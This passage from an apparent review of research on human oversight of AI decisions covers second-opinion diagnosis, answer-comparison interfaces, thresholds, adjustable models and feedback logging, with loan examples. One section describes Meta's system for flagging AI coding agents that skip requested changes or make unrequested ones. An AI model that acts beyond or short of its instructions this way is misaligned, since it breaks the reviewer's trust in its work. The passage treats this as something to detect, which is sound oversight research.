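These results give little evidence that the table itself helped. The 75% baseline is the second-opinion group's own first answers, so the rise to 82% includes any gain from simply reconsidering those answers. The AI-first group allows a comparison between different people, but no group used the AI without the table. Everyone who improved had also seen GPT-4's diagnoses, and GPT-4 alone scored at least 87%, so a doctor who copied its analysis and ignored the table would have done well.

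The AI-first group, which had the higher score, could also choose whether to open the table. In the second-opinion group, the table was supposed to appear automatically but was missing in 10% of cases.

Everett and colleagues credit their tailored system with the improvement because ordinary GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' scores in an earlier trial with the same cases. The doctors' baseline and the AI's own score were similar in both trials, which suggests that something about the new arrangement helped. But the trials differed in more than the table. The new system prompted doctors to paste in the whole case and then answered the test questions in a set structure, whereas doctors in the earlier trial had to decide what to ask. Doctors in the new trial were also more experienced with AI. About 32% of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in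 the new one.

Researchers could test the table by giving two groups the same AI analysis and showing the table to only one. Until someone runs that trial, a hospital has reason to give doctors a well-prompted AI but much less reason to pay extra for the table.

### One AI answer and another

AI companies often train language models on people's choices between two answers. These choices can reveal differences that don't show up when people rate each answer separately. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs that had received identical helpfulness scores.

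Comparing two long answers is hard work, though, because a point in the third sentence of one may correspond to a point in the last sentence of the other. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface that does some of this matching:

- GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information. "He has written and directed two short films" becomes one claim about writing and one about directing.
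- A second model scores how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the interface prints less relevant claims in lighter grey.
- The software draws a line between similar claims in the two answers and labels it with a keyword. Pointing at a claim highlights its partner and the original sentences.

The full answers stay available next to the lists. If a bank's AI drafted two replies to a customer, an officer could see at once that both mention the fee but only one mentions the deadline.

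The researchers asked 160 people to choose the more helpful of two answers, five times with this interface and five times with ordinary text. Participants' choices matched the reference label 66.3% of the time with the interface and 61.6% with ordinary text. The gain was 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out people who were completely certain of their choices. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with the interface, or about six and a half extra minutes for each additional matching choice.

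Those percentages measure agreement with other people's preferences, as recorded in a public dataset, and nobody checked whether the preferred answer was correct. Guessing would give 50%. Still, higher agreement is some evidence of more careful reading, because hurried choices add noise.

It is unclear which part of the interface helped. In a follow-up, 36 people made three comparisons with each of three versions. They matched the reference 66.7% of the time with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63.0% without the shading. With 108 choices per version, that is one fewer match without the links and four fewer without the shading than with the full interface.

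Splitting an answer into claims hides how those claims fit together. Shi and colleagues say that the interface doesn't suit judgments of tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that people might stop reading the text as a whole. The grey shading also depends on a model's estimate of what matters. If it fades the sentence about an early-repayment penalty, the officer may skip the only difference that will cost the customer money.

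### Evidence for and evidence against

A display can also lay out the evidence on a question and leave the answer to the reviewer. For the loan, the officer might pick the hypothesis "he will repay" and see his steady salary listed as evidence for it and two late payments as evidence against it, then do the same for "he will default". *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this approach, known as *evaluative AI* or *hypothesis-driven support*, with systems that "recommend and defend". The approach addresses the earlier criticism that ordinary explanations support only the option the AI has chosen.

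One fact-checking experiment suggests that withholding the AI's verdict can help reviewers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts on which an AI had low confidence. Some forms of assistance improved their accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong. Showing only the evidence and the search results raised accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on the items the AI judged correctly and did no apparent harm on the others. The paper notes that the evidence may have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. That is a good reason to show reviewers the evidence and not only the conclusion.

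In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared the two approaches directly. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some of the words were chosen to mislead. A simulated AI was right 70% of the time. One group worked without it, three received recommendations in different forms, and a fifth could explore evidence and uncertainty but got no recommendation.

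Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (*d′*) differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion (*c*) did. Here, *c* describes how much evidence a person needs before saying that the theme is present, so a lower *c* means they need less.

| Support | Change in *c*, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
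| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The tools for exploring alternatives didn't cancel the effect of a recommendation already on the screen. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their threshold for judging a theme real shifted just as much as other people's.

Calling the shift a bias is only partly fair, because recommendations moved people towards neutral from a very cautious baseline of 1.16. For a person with a *d′* of 1, a fall in *c* from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the share of real themes she finds from about 25% to 37%, and the share of false themes she accepts from about 5% to 9%. If a "theme" is a match between a suspect and a crime, nearly doubling the false matches is serious, but a bank screening for fraud might welcome catching more of it. In both cases, whoever runs the system should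 choose the trade-off, and they couldn't tell from an accuracy figure that it had changed.

The advantage of hypothesis-driven support is also less certain than it looks in the table. Its estimated shift of −0.09 has a standard error of 0.06 and differs by only 0.10 from the shift for a plain recommendation. It was also slower, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle against 28.9. At the same ratio, a four-minute loan review would take nearly seven minutes, and the lender's officers could check about 215 applications a day instead of 360.

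Hypothesis-driven support also relies on the AI to find the evidence. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke point out in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that the reviewer usually takes no part in producing it. If the software misses a fact in the customer's favour, the two-column layout can still make the evidence look balanced.

### Old version and new

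When an AI edits existing text, the reviewer can look at only the changes. The software matches the unchanged passages and marks what the new version adds or deletes, a view programmers call a *diff*. This saves a lot of reading when an AI has changed ten lines of a thousand-line file.

A diff shows what changed but not why. It also doesn't show changes that the AI should have made but didn't. If the officer asks an AI to correct the interest rate in a contract and add a cancellation clause, and the AI only corrects the rate, the diff will mark the new rate but not the missing clause.

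*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta meant to fill both gaps for AI-written code. One model reads the developer's conversation with the coding agent, but not the code, and infers what she wanted. Another reads the code change, but not the conversation, and describes in plain language what the change does. A third compares the two accounts, looking for requests that the agent didn't carry out and changes that nobody requested, and scores the change from 0 (perfect alignment) to 100. On 118 test changes, its scores agreed closely with those of human annotators.

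The system also ranks the parts of a diff that most need a person's attention. Marked changes give a renamed variable the same colour as a deleted security check, and the ranking is meant to address this. Meta's test counted only problems that a human reviewer had raised and that the diff alone could reveal, so it can't show whether the ranking finds problems that people miss. The results also come from Meta itself.

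Comments on a diff seem to work best next to the lines they concern. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers ignored most AI comments on a whole pull request and acted more often on comments attached to a particular block of changes. Placement solves only part of the problem, since developers changed their code after 60% of valid human comments but after at most 19% of valid comments from any AI tool.

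The order of the changes can also affect whether reviewers find a defect. Common review tools list changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. *First Come First Served* (2022) planted two defects in different files and asked 106 people to review them. For one defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. Position made no difference for the other, so some mistakes apparently stand out wherever they are.

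In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for the same effect in 330,343 real pull requests. Of the files listed first, 56.7% later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. The association is weak, and position may not be the cause. Files late in the alphabet may contain different kinds of code, and only large pull requests have a thirtieth file. The measure also counts more than half of all files as faulty, so it probably includes many bugs that no reviewer could have seen at the time.

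Rahman and colleagues also found that each additional file in a pull request cut the odds of any one file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. They suggest ordering files by risk or dependency and showing which files have had little attention. For an AI agent's changes, the software could put the riskiest file first and, before the reviewer approves, flag any file she hasn't opened.

### Where comparisons mislead

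The order in which two AI answers appear seems to affect people's choices only slightly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators chose the second answer a little more often, a difference of 5.1%, possibly in part because better models wrote more of the second answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated some comparisons with the two answers swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. If the option the AI recommends always appears on the left, the effect of its quality on people's choices can't be separated from the effect of its position. Randomising the order is easy and stops even a small preference for one position from consistently favouring one option.

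Length is harder to randomise, and a longer answer can look more thorough without being more accurate. Shi and colleagues excluded pairs that differed by more than 30 words for this reason, so their result doesn't cover answers of very different lengths. A longer answer would also produce a longer list of claims, which could make the problem worse. *OffsetBias* (2024) found that length began to sway AI judges when a bad answer was more than twice as long as a good one. That threshold may not apply to people, but it matters to a bank that uses an AI judge to choose which two drafts the officer sees.

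A display that marks every difference can also draw attention to the wrong ones. Suppose an AI redrafts a loan offer, making 30 harmless wording changes but also changing the term from 48 months to 84. The officer sees 31 marks of the same colour. If she checks ten at random, she has about a one-in-three chance of catching the error. The software could list changes to amounts, dates and names separately, since these are easy to detect and often matter most.

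Showing two options side by side also suggests that one of them must be good enough. In *PARIKSHA*, people picked a winner in 53% of the pairs where they had marked both answers as containing made-up content, and AI judges did so in 87%. Choosing the less bad answer isn't necessarily a mistake, but the officer may then send it to a customer. A "neither" button lets her reject both, and a separate question about whether the chosen answer is acceptable would catch cases where she forgets to use the button.

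Neither precaution helps when the reviewer and the AI make the same error, as they did on 30 of the thousand loans. Marking disagreements more clearly even draws attention away from such cases. In the heart-scan study, treating a patient as positive whenever either the cardiologist or the AI flagged disease would have raised the number of positive patients from 153 to 189, but it would still have missed any sick patients among the 474 whom both had cleared.

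Finding errors that both answers share requires information from outside the comparison, such as the result of a further test, a document neither side has used, or the judgment of a second reviewer who hasn't seen either answer. A bank can't check every agreement this way, but it can include some in its random sample. It should also avoid labelling a row "confirmed" just because two answers match, particularly if the officer and the model both took the customer's debts from the same outdated credit report.

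## Letting reviewers adjust inputs, thresholds and results

An officer who finds that a credit report is out of date can overrule the model, or she can correct the debt figure and rerun the model to see whether the old figure caused the refusal. The second option requires *parameter adjustment*, meaning controls that change the AI's inputs, thresholds, weights or result.

Several experiments have found that people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust it. Whether their decisions improve depends on what they change and whether they have relevant information that the model lacks.

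### What each control changes

| Control | What the reviewer enters | What the software recomputes | What she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case data | A corrected or hypothetical fact, such as debts of €3,400 instead of €9,400 | The prediction for this case | The old and new predictions |
| Threshold | A new cut-off, or the costs of the two kinds of error | Which cases the system flags; the scores stay the same | The new number of flags and, for past cases, the errors |
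| Weights or constraints | How much each factor counts, or a rule such as "repayments below 35% of income" | The scores, ranking or permitted options | A reordered or shorter list |
| Search for similar cases | A feature or example to match | Which past cases the search returns | A new set of cases |
| Final result | Her own decision or figure | Nothing, except totals that include it | Her answer next to the AI's |

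In a *what-if test*, the reviewer changes one or more facts in the case and the software runs the model again. Suppose the model gives the customer a 14% risk of default with debts of €9,400, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. The officer corrects the debts to €3,400, the risk falls to 7% and the recommendation changes to approval. The software should then ask for the document that supports the correction and update the file. If she instead enters a salary the customer doesn't have, to see how close he came to approval, the software should discard the result afterwards.

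What-if tests can mislead when the officer changes one input but not a related one. If the officer removes the car loan from the customer's total debts but leaves its €250 instalment in his monthly outgoings, the model scores a customer who couldn't exist. The test also shows only how the model's prediction changes. A higher salary may lower the predicted risk because well-paid customers differ from others in many ways, so a pay rise wouldn't necessarily make this customer more likely to repay.

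*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may learn more about a model by changing its inputs and seeing how the prediction changes than by looking at fixed charts. The paper's experiment used only fixed charts, so it doesn't test this.

Weights are harder to adjust sensibly. Suppose the bank scores two applicants from 0 to 1 on stable income and low debt. The first gets 0.9 and 0.4, and the second gets 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights, the second applicant ranks first (0.70 to 0.65). If income counts for 70%, the first applicant does (0.75 to 0.66). When the weights express priorities, such as speed against cost in a delivery plan, the reviewer may be the right person to set them. When a model has learned its weights from thousands of past repayments, changing them by hand will usually make its predictions worse, unless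 the reviewer knows that something has changed since.

A reviewer may do better choosing between complete models. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that people who can choose a forecasting model and its parameters may be more satisfied and make fewer changes to the forecasts later. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they don't always pick the best one.

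Search controls let reviewers change the evidence shown next to a recommendation without changing the recommendation itself. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) built such controls for pathologists who compare a tissue sample with images from past patients. The pathologists could mark the region that mattered, pick good examples from the results or move sliders for particular features. They found more useful images this way and trusted the system more, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. They also used the controls to work out whether a poor result was the algorithm's mistake or their own. An officer could similarly ask to see past customers with irregular income instead of those with the same salary.

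Changing the final result needs no new calculation, so it works even for information the model has no field for, such as a letter from an employer. But if a reviewer changes the result because a debt figure is wrong, the wrong figure stays in the file and may affect the customer's next application.

### Where to set the threshold

The bank must decide how much risk is too much before a predicted risk can become a recommendation. Let *p* be the chance that a customer will default, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the system flags a customer for refusal who would have repaid, the false alarm costs C_FP. If it doesn't flag a customer who defaults, the miss costs C_FN.

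Flagging him has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if he would have repaid. Approving him has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false alarm makes the bank refuse a customer who would have repaid, it loses €500 in profit. If a customer defaults, it loses €4,500. The threshold for refusing a loan is then a default risk of 500 / (500 + 4,500) = 10%, so the bank should refuse a customer with a 15% risk, even though he would probably repay.

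The next table applies four thresholds to 1,000 invented applications. A well-calibrated model gives 500 applicants a 2% risk, 200 a 4% risk, 160 a 15% risk, 100 a 35% risk and 40 a 70% risk.

| Threshold | Flagged | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 12 | 77 | €352,500 |
| 0.2 | 140 | 77 | 42 | €227,500 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 213 | 18 | €187,500 |
| 0.03 | 500 | 405 | 10 | €247,500 |

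Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 prevents 24 misses and adds 136 false alarms. Both numbers come from the 160 applicants with a 15% risk, and the model still doesn't separate those who will default from those who won't. In signal-detection terms, the bank has changed the criterion *c* but not the sensitivity *d′*. The bank needs better information, such as correct debt figures, to reduce misses and false alarms at the same time.

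The threshold that loses the bank the least money, 0.1, is far from the most accurate. The system makes 231 mistakes at 0.1 and 89 at 0.5, but a manager who chose 0.5 for its accuracy would nearly double the bank's losses.

The formula depends on well-calibrated risk estimates. If only 8% of the 160 applicants with a stated risk of 15% actually default, refusing each of them costs the bank €460 on average, while approving each costs €360, so the bank loses €16,000 by trusting the stated figure. The right threshold also depends on what a flag does. If it only sends the file to an officer, a false alarm takes a few minutes of her time instead of losing the bank a customer, so the threshold should be lower, as long as she has time to review the extra files.

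### Willingness to use an adjustable model

*Algorithm aversion* is people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know is imperfect, even if it does better than a person. In earlier experiments by the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, most people chose an algorithm's forecasts over their own when they knew nothing about its performance. They were much less likely to choose them after seeing the algorithm make mistakes, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecasts.

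Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. Participants used nine facts about each of a group of American high-school students to predict how the students had ranked on a maths test, and earned a bonus for accuracy. They knew that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Some had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's exact forecasts. Others had the same choice but could change the model's forecasts within a limit.

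Bohlen and colleagues tested the idea again with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the maths test again with 292 people, but asked them to choose between a model's forecasts and another person's.

| Forecast and permitted change | Chose the model when they couldn't adjust it | Chose the model when they could |
|---|---|---|
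| Test rank, up to 10 points | 32% | 76% |
| Test rank, up to 2 points | 47% | 68% |
| Bike rentals, up to 50 bikes | 51% | 74% |
| Test rank, any amount, model or another person | 66% | 73% |

A little control seems to be enough to get people to choose the model. In the experiment with the 2-point limit, other participants had limits of 5 or 10 points, and 71% of each group chose the model. People who chose it didn't use all the freedom they had. They moved its forecasts by an average of 5 points under the 10-point limit and 1.3 points under the 2-point limit.

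Part of this effect also occurs when the forecasts come from a person. In a study by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting participants adjust another person's forecasts by up to 5 points raised the share who used them from 21% to 41%. Letting participants adjust a model's forecasts by the same amount raised the share from 46% to 69%. People apparently want some control over any forecast they know to be imperfect.

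Sele and Chugunova's result supports the same conclusion. They told participants that the model and the other person were equally accurate, and two-thirds of choices favoured the model even when participants couldn't change its forecasts. People who choose their own judgment over a model's may therefore be overrating themselves rather than showing a particular dislike of algorithms.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people identified aircraft with advice that was sometimes wrong. Both the general public and a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The paper codes every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion and finds rates of 45.1% and 44.4% for the two groups. "Underreliance" would be a safer label, since a person may reject correct advice simply because she feels sure of her own answer.

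All these experiments gave people control over the forecast itself. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* calls this *outcome control* and contrasts it with *process control*, a say in how developers build the tool. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested both kinds of control on online participants. Choosing the training algorithm reduced aversion, but choosing the input factors did not. Giving people both kinds of control worked no better than giving them one. The study only partly reproduced the earlier findings on outcome control, so its effect may be less dependable than the table suggests.

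A bank could offer process control by having its officers help choose the next model. Unlike a slider on every file, this gives them influence without letting them change individual results. Choosing the input factors could still be useful to an officer who knows which data are unreliable. The experiment doesn't rule this out, since it measured willingness to use the model and its participants were online recruits.

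### What adjustment does to accuracy

In the bike experiment, people who could not change the model's predictions were off by 128 bikes on average. Those who could change them by up to 50 were off by 110, and those who could change them freely were off by 100. Adjustment seems to have helped, though all three groups did worse than the model alone, which was off by about 80.

Most of the improvement came from more people using the model. In the fixed group, about half used it and would have been off by roughly 80. For the group to average 128, the rest must have been off by about 179. If those two figures stayed the same when 74% of people used the model, the average would fall to 106 without anyone changing a prediction. The actual average was 110, so the changes themselves seem to have done slight harm. (This is a rough estimate, because the people who reject an adjustable model may differ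 from those who reject a fixed one.)

Everyone in the free-adjustment group saw the model's predictions, and submitting them unchanged would have reduced the group's average error by about 20 bikes. Bohlen and colleagues point out that 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and that 67 of those had access to its predictions. Some of them may have found real errors in the model's predictions, but each participant made only 20 predictions, so luck could also explain some of the result.

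The third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues compared limited and free adjustment more directly. In the first of two rounds, they assigned 818 people to use the model's exact forecasts, change them by up to 10 points or change them freely. The free-adjustment group made significantly larger errors than the group that used the exact forecasts. The group with the 10-point limit did about as well as the exact-forecast group.

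People then saw their results and chose a method for the second round.

| Method in the second round | Average error, in percentile points |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |
| Model, changed freely | 20.3 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, changed by up to 10 points | 17.9 |

The difference between 17.9 and 18.2 may be due to chance, so even limited changes didn't clearly improve on the model. The people in each row had also chosen their own method, and careful people may have chosen differently from careless ones. However, the researchers randomly assigned people the option of making either limited or free changes, and those with the limited option did better on average. Both groups were equally satisfied in the first round, so the limit improved accuracy with no apparent loss of satisfaction.

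Limiting the number of forecasts people can change is less reliable than limiting the size of each change. In an earlier draft, Dietvorst and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,040 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Some could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. This made them much more willing to use the model (77%, compared with 47% for a fixed model they couldn't adjust), but they were only about as accurate as people with the fixed model. Those who could change every forecast by up to five ranks did somewhat better, a marginally significant difference.

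In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people could change the recommendations without limit, and their changes made the predictions less accurate. They changed recommendations with large errors less often than those with small errors, and tended to change them by less. They also rated their confidence at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for people who couldn't make changes. A bank that judged its controls by officers' confidence would have wrongly concluded that the changes helped.

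A likely reason is that participants saw only the nine facts that the model had already used, so nothing on the screen showed when a student would do far better than those facts suggested. Participants could correct forecasts that looked odd, but the worst errors may have looked ordinary.

### Which changes help

Company forecasters often know things that a model doesn't, such as a planned sales promotion. In 2009, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues studied manual changes to demand forecasts at supply-chain companies. According to Dietvorst and colleagues' summary, the experts' large changes reduced errors, but small, unnecessary ones did not help.

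The apparent conflict with the case for limiting people to small changes comes from a difference in what the two groups knew. Participants predicting students' test ranks had no private information, so a limit mostly stopped them from adding mistakes. An expert who knows that a major customer has cancelled an order should make a large change, and a tight limit would stop her. A small change is more often a matter of taste, since someone with a solid reason would usually move the forecast further.

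The loan officer can justify a large change with a letter proving that a debt no longer exists, but a feeling that the credit limit should be €5,800 instead of €6,000 probably isn't worth acting on. She should also enter the letter's facts as case data where possible, so that the model can calculate how much they matter.

### How adjustment goes wrong

An officer who already wants to approve a loan can keep changing inputs until the model recommends approval. She might count a bonus as regular income, lengthen the repayment period and leave out a card the customer rarely uses. If she has five defensible changes to try, and each has an independent 20% chance of reversing the recommendation, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. The file will then show that the model recommended approval and the officer followed it. This is worse than an open override, because the officer and the model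 appear to have reached the same conclusion independently.

Another mistake is to fit the settings to the last case. Suppose a customer with a predicted risk of 4% defaults, and the officer lowers the threshold from 0.1 to 0.03 to prevent a repeat. If the model is well calibrated, about 8 of the 200 customers at that risk level will default, so a single default is no evidence of a bad threshold. With the new threshold, the officer prevents those 8 defaults but also refuses 192 people who would have repaid, and the total cost rises by €60,000. The same reaction to a visible error drives algorithm aversion, but here the officer keeps using the model with worse settings.

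Officers may also choose different settings. If one uses a threshold of 0.1 and her colleague uses 0.2, the 160 applicants with a 15% risk (16% of all applicants) get different recommendations depending on which officer reviews them. This is unfair to those applicants and prevents the bank from comparing the two officers' results. The bank should therefore set the thresholds and weights that apply to everyone, while the officer should be able to correct the facts of each case she reviews.

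### Limits, previews, logs and reset

Capping changes to the final result has the best experimental support of these safeguards, at least where the reviewer has no information beyond the model's inputs. The bank might let an officer move a recommended credit limit of €6,000 by up to €600 without explanation. But if she has found a debt that makes €3,000 the right limit, the lowest limit she can set is still €2,400 too high. She needs a way to exceed the cap, perhaps by naming the document that justifies the change. A cap with no exception would also conflict with her freedom to override the system under Article 14.

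A preview shows how a new setting would have affected past cases before anyone applies it to new ones. For example, it could show that lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 would have prevented 24 defaults among 1,000 past applicants but turned away 136 good customers. Seeing both numbers makes it harder for a reviewer to overreact to a single default.

Previews of loan decisions are limited because the bank never learns whether the customers it refused would have repaid. If it has been using a threshold of 0.2, it knows how the applicants with a 15% risk turned out and can test a lower threshold. It can't test a threshold of 0.5 this way, because it refused everyone with a 35% risk. For those customers the preview can show only the model's estimate, and the software should label it as one. A manager who tries dozens of settings on the same past loans may also pick one that fits those loans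 by chance, so the bank should check the final choice on loans that weren't used in the search.

The log should keep the original recommendation, every changed value, the reason for each change and the number of attempts. An auditor could then tell an officer who corrected one debt from one who ran the model nine times. Without the original recommendation, the bank can't calculate *a* and *s* properly, because an officer who changed values until the recommendation matched their own decision will appear to have accepted the model's advice. The log should also mark hypothetical values so nobody later uses them as corrections for training.

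A reset button returns the system to the bank's approved settings. The software should also reset them automatically when the officer opens a new file, or a hypothetical salary she entered for one customer might affect the next customer's recommendation. While any setting differs from the approved one, the screen should display a prominent notice next to the recommendation.

### On-screen controls and chat

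A reviewer can also change settings by typing instructions to a language model. She might write "assume the car loan is paid off and spread the repayments over 36 months", and the software would change three fields, including the monthly instalment, which she might have forgotten. With on-screen controls, she'd have to find each field herself. Typed instructions also allow requests that the designer didn't foresee.

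The weakness of chat is that instructions can be ambiguous. "Be stricter about debt" could mean a lower threshold, a higher weight on debt or a limit on repayments, and each would affect different customers. A slider stays on the screen and shows its current value and range, while a chat instruction from ten messages ago may still apply after the officer has forgotten it. Chat can also reward persuasive reviewers, whereas a slider requires them to choose a number. In the graduate-admissions experiment in the previous section, a well-argued mistake could change the AI's weights.

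Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, compared a chat interface with a dashboard of charts and tables. The 134 industrial decision-makers in the study, each assigned to one interface, completed three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. Chat required less mental effort overall and was faster for the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Accuracy wasn't consistently higher with either interface. Participants didn't prefer chat as the only basis for later decisions. Participants who rated themselves as better with data didn't reliably benefit more from either interface.

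These participants were finding and combining information, not adjusting a model, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about settings. It suggests that chat saves effort for simple requests, but that people still want something they can inspect for complex ones. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two.

The bank could, for example, let the officer type her request and have the software fill in the ordinary controls. She'd see "existing debts: €9,400 → €3,400" and "monthly outgoings: €250 lower", and correct any mistakes before running the model. The log would store the values along with her request, so another officer could repeat the test without guessing what she meant.

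## Recording reviewers' corrections and learning from them

A log that lets another officer repeat a test can also help the bank improve its model. *Feedback capture* means recording reviewers' acceptances, edits, reasons and ratings for later use. For example, if officers keep correcting the same debt field, the bank can repair the software that reads credit reports so that officers no longer have to correct that field.

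However, officers create these records while trying to finish a file rather than teach a model. An officer who clicks "accept" may have checked every figure, or may have been rushing to finish work for the day.

### What each form of feedback reveals

| Form | What the bank learns | Cost to the reviewer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Whether she went along with the recommendation | Nothing beyond the decision itself | She may have accepted without checking |
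| Edit | What she changed, and to what | Nothing extra if she needs the corrected version anyway | It doesn't show why she made the change |
| Reason code | Which reason she picked from a fixed list | A click or two | She may pick whatever closes the window |
| Free-text critique | Her reason in her own words, including ones nobody foresaw | Typing | Few people write anything, and someone has to read it |
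| Rating | How good she thought the recommendation was | A click and a moment's thought | One officer's 4 may be another's 3 |
| Paired choice | Which of two answers she prefers | Reading two answers instead of one | Both may be bad |

Choosing between two answers can take reviewers a long time when the answers are long. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, asked nurse practitioners which of two AI-written hospital summaries stuck more closely to the patient's notes. Ninety judgments took 30 hours, or 20 minutes each. Interfaces such as DxHF, which matches up the claims in two answers, are designed to help reviewers choose more carefully, but the choices still take time.

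Comments that people make anyway require no extra effort from them, but are hard to use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) searched ordinary conversations with AI systems for remarks about the answers. Training a model on this feedback improved its score on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

### A minimal record

| Field | Loan example | What the bank can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
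| Case | The application as it stood, with debts of €9,400 | Reconstruct what the model got wrong |
| Model version | 3.2 | Tell a current fault from one it has already fixed |
| What the screen showed | "Refuse", 95% confidence, a link to the credit report | Separate the effect of the display from that of the recommendation |
| Reviewer's first answer | "Approve", before she saw the recommendation | Calculate *a* and *s* |
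| Final answer | "Approve" | Compare her decision with the model's |
| Reason | Car loan paid off last month | Tell a data error from a difference in judgment |
| Time spent | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Spot approvals that took four seconds |
| Later outcome | Blank, then "repaid" | Check whether anyone was right |

Time spent is the least informative of these fields, except when it is implausibly short. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check supposedly AI-generated emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged the figure correctly or not. But those who spent longer on the whole task did somewhat better once the analysis controlled for other differences between them.

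### Why acceptance is weak evidence

Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers catch 50 of the errors and accept everything else. The software stores the 950 accepted recommendations as confirmed, although 50 of them are wrong. The 95% acceptance rate therefore overstates the AI's accuracy, which is 90%.

If the reviewers become careless and catch only 20 errors, the acceptance rate rises to 98%. A manager who watched only that figure would think the model had improved. In general, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *q* the share of those that reviewers catch and *f* the share of right recommendations that they reject,

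acceptance rate = 1 − *eq* − (1 − *e*)*f*.

The bank knows the left-hand side but none of the three quantities on the right, so it can't work out the error rate from acceptances alone.

The stored decisions are also a poor test for a new model. In the first example, the old model matches the reviewers' final answers in 950 of 1,000 cases, a score of 95%. If the reviewers replaced the 50 errors they caught with right answers, a perfect model would get the same score, because it would disagree with the 50 wrong answers they confirmed.

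Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much reviewed labels can make a model look more accurate than it is. Online workers labelled the themes in 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19, and a majority of five people decided each label. The researchers compared GPT-4's labels with the majority's using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found.

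GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked without AI and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both comparisons. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, appeared four times in the unaided labels and 19 times in the aided ones. Themes are partly a matter of opinion, so the unaided labels weren't necessarily right. But a developer with only the aided labels couldn't have known how much of the agreement came from the suggestions.

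### Reasons that explain nothing

Hospitals have a lot of experience asking reviewers for reasons. Their prescribing software warns of dangerous drug combinations and often prompts clinicians to give a reason when they override a warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that many studies have found that clinicians often override these warnings.

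*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where the software offered a menu of eleven options. Users gave no reason for 37.7% of the overrides and chose "physician approved override" for 43.3%, so roughly four in five records don't explain why someone overrode the alert. Users typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", which leaves about one usable comment per thousand overrides.

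Even when a reviewer gives a sensible reason for an override, it may describe an action they don't go on to take. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care. Just over two-thirds were appropriate, but clinicians carried out the action they had said they would take in fewer than two-thirds of those cases.

Recorded reasons for overriding an alert can be uninformative partly because of the options clinicians are given. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode about 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The 98 free-text comments were more useful for fixing the alert because clinicians described problems that need different repairs, such as that another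 doctor was responsible, the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, the advice was wrong or the alert interrupted their work.

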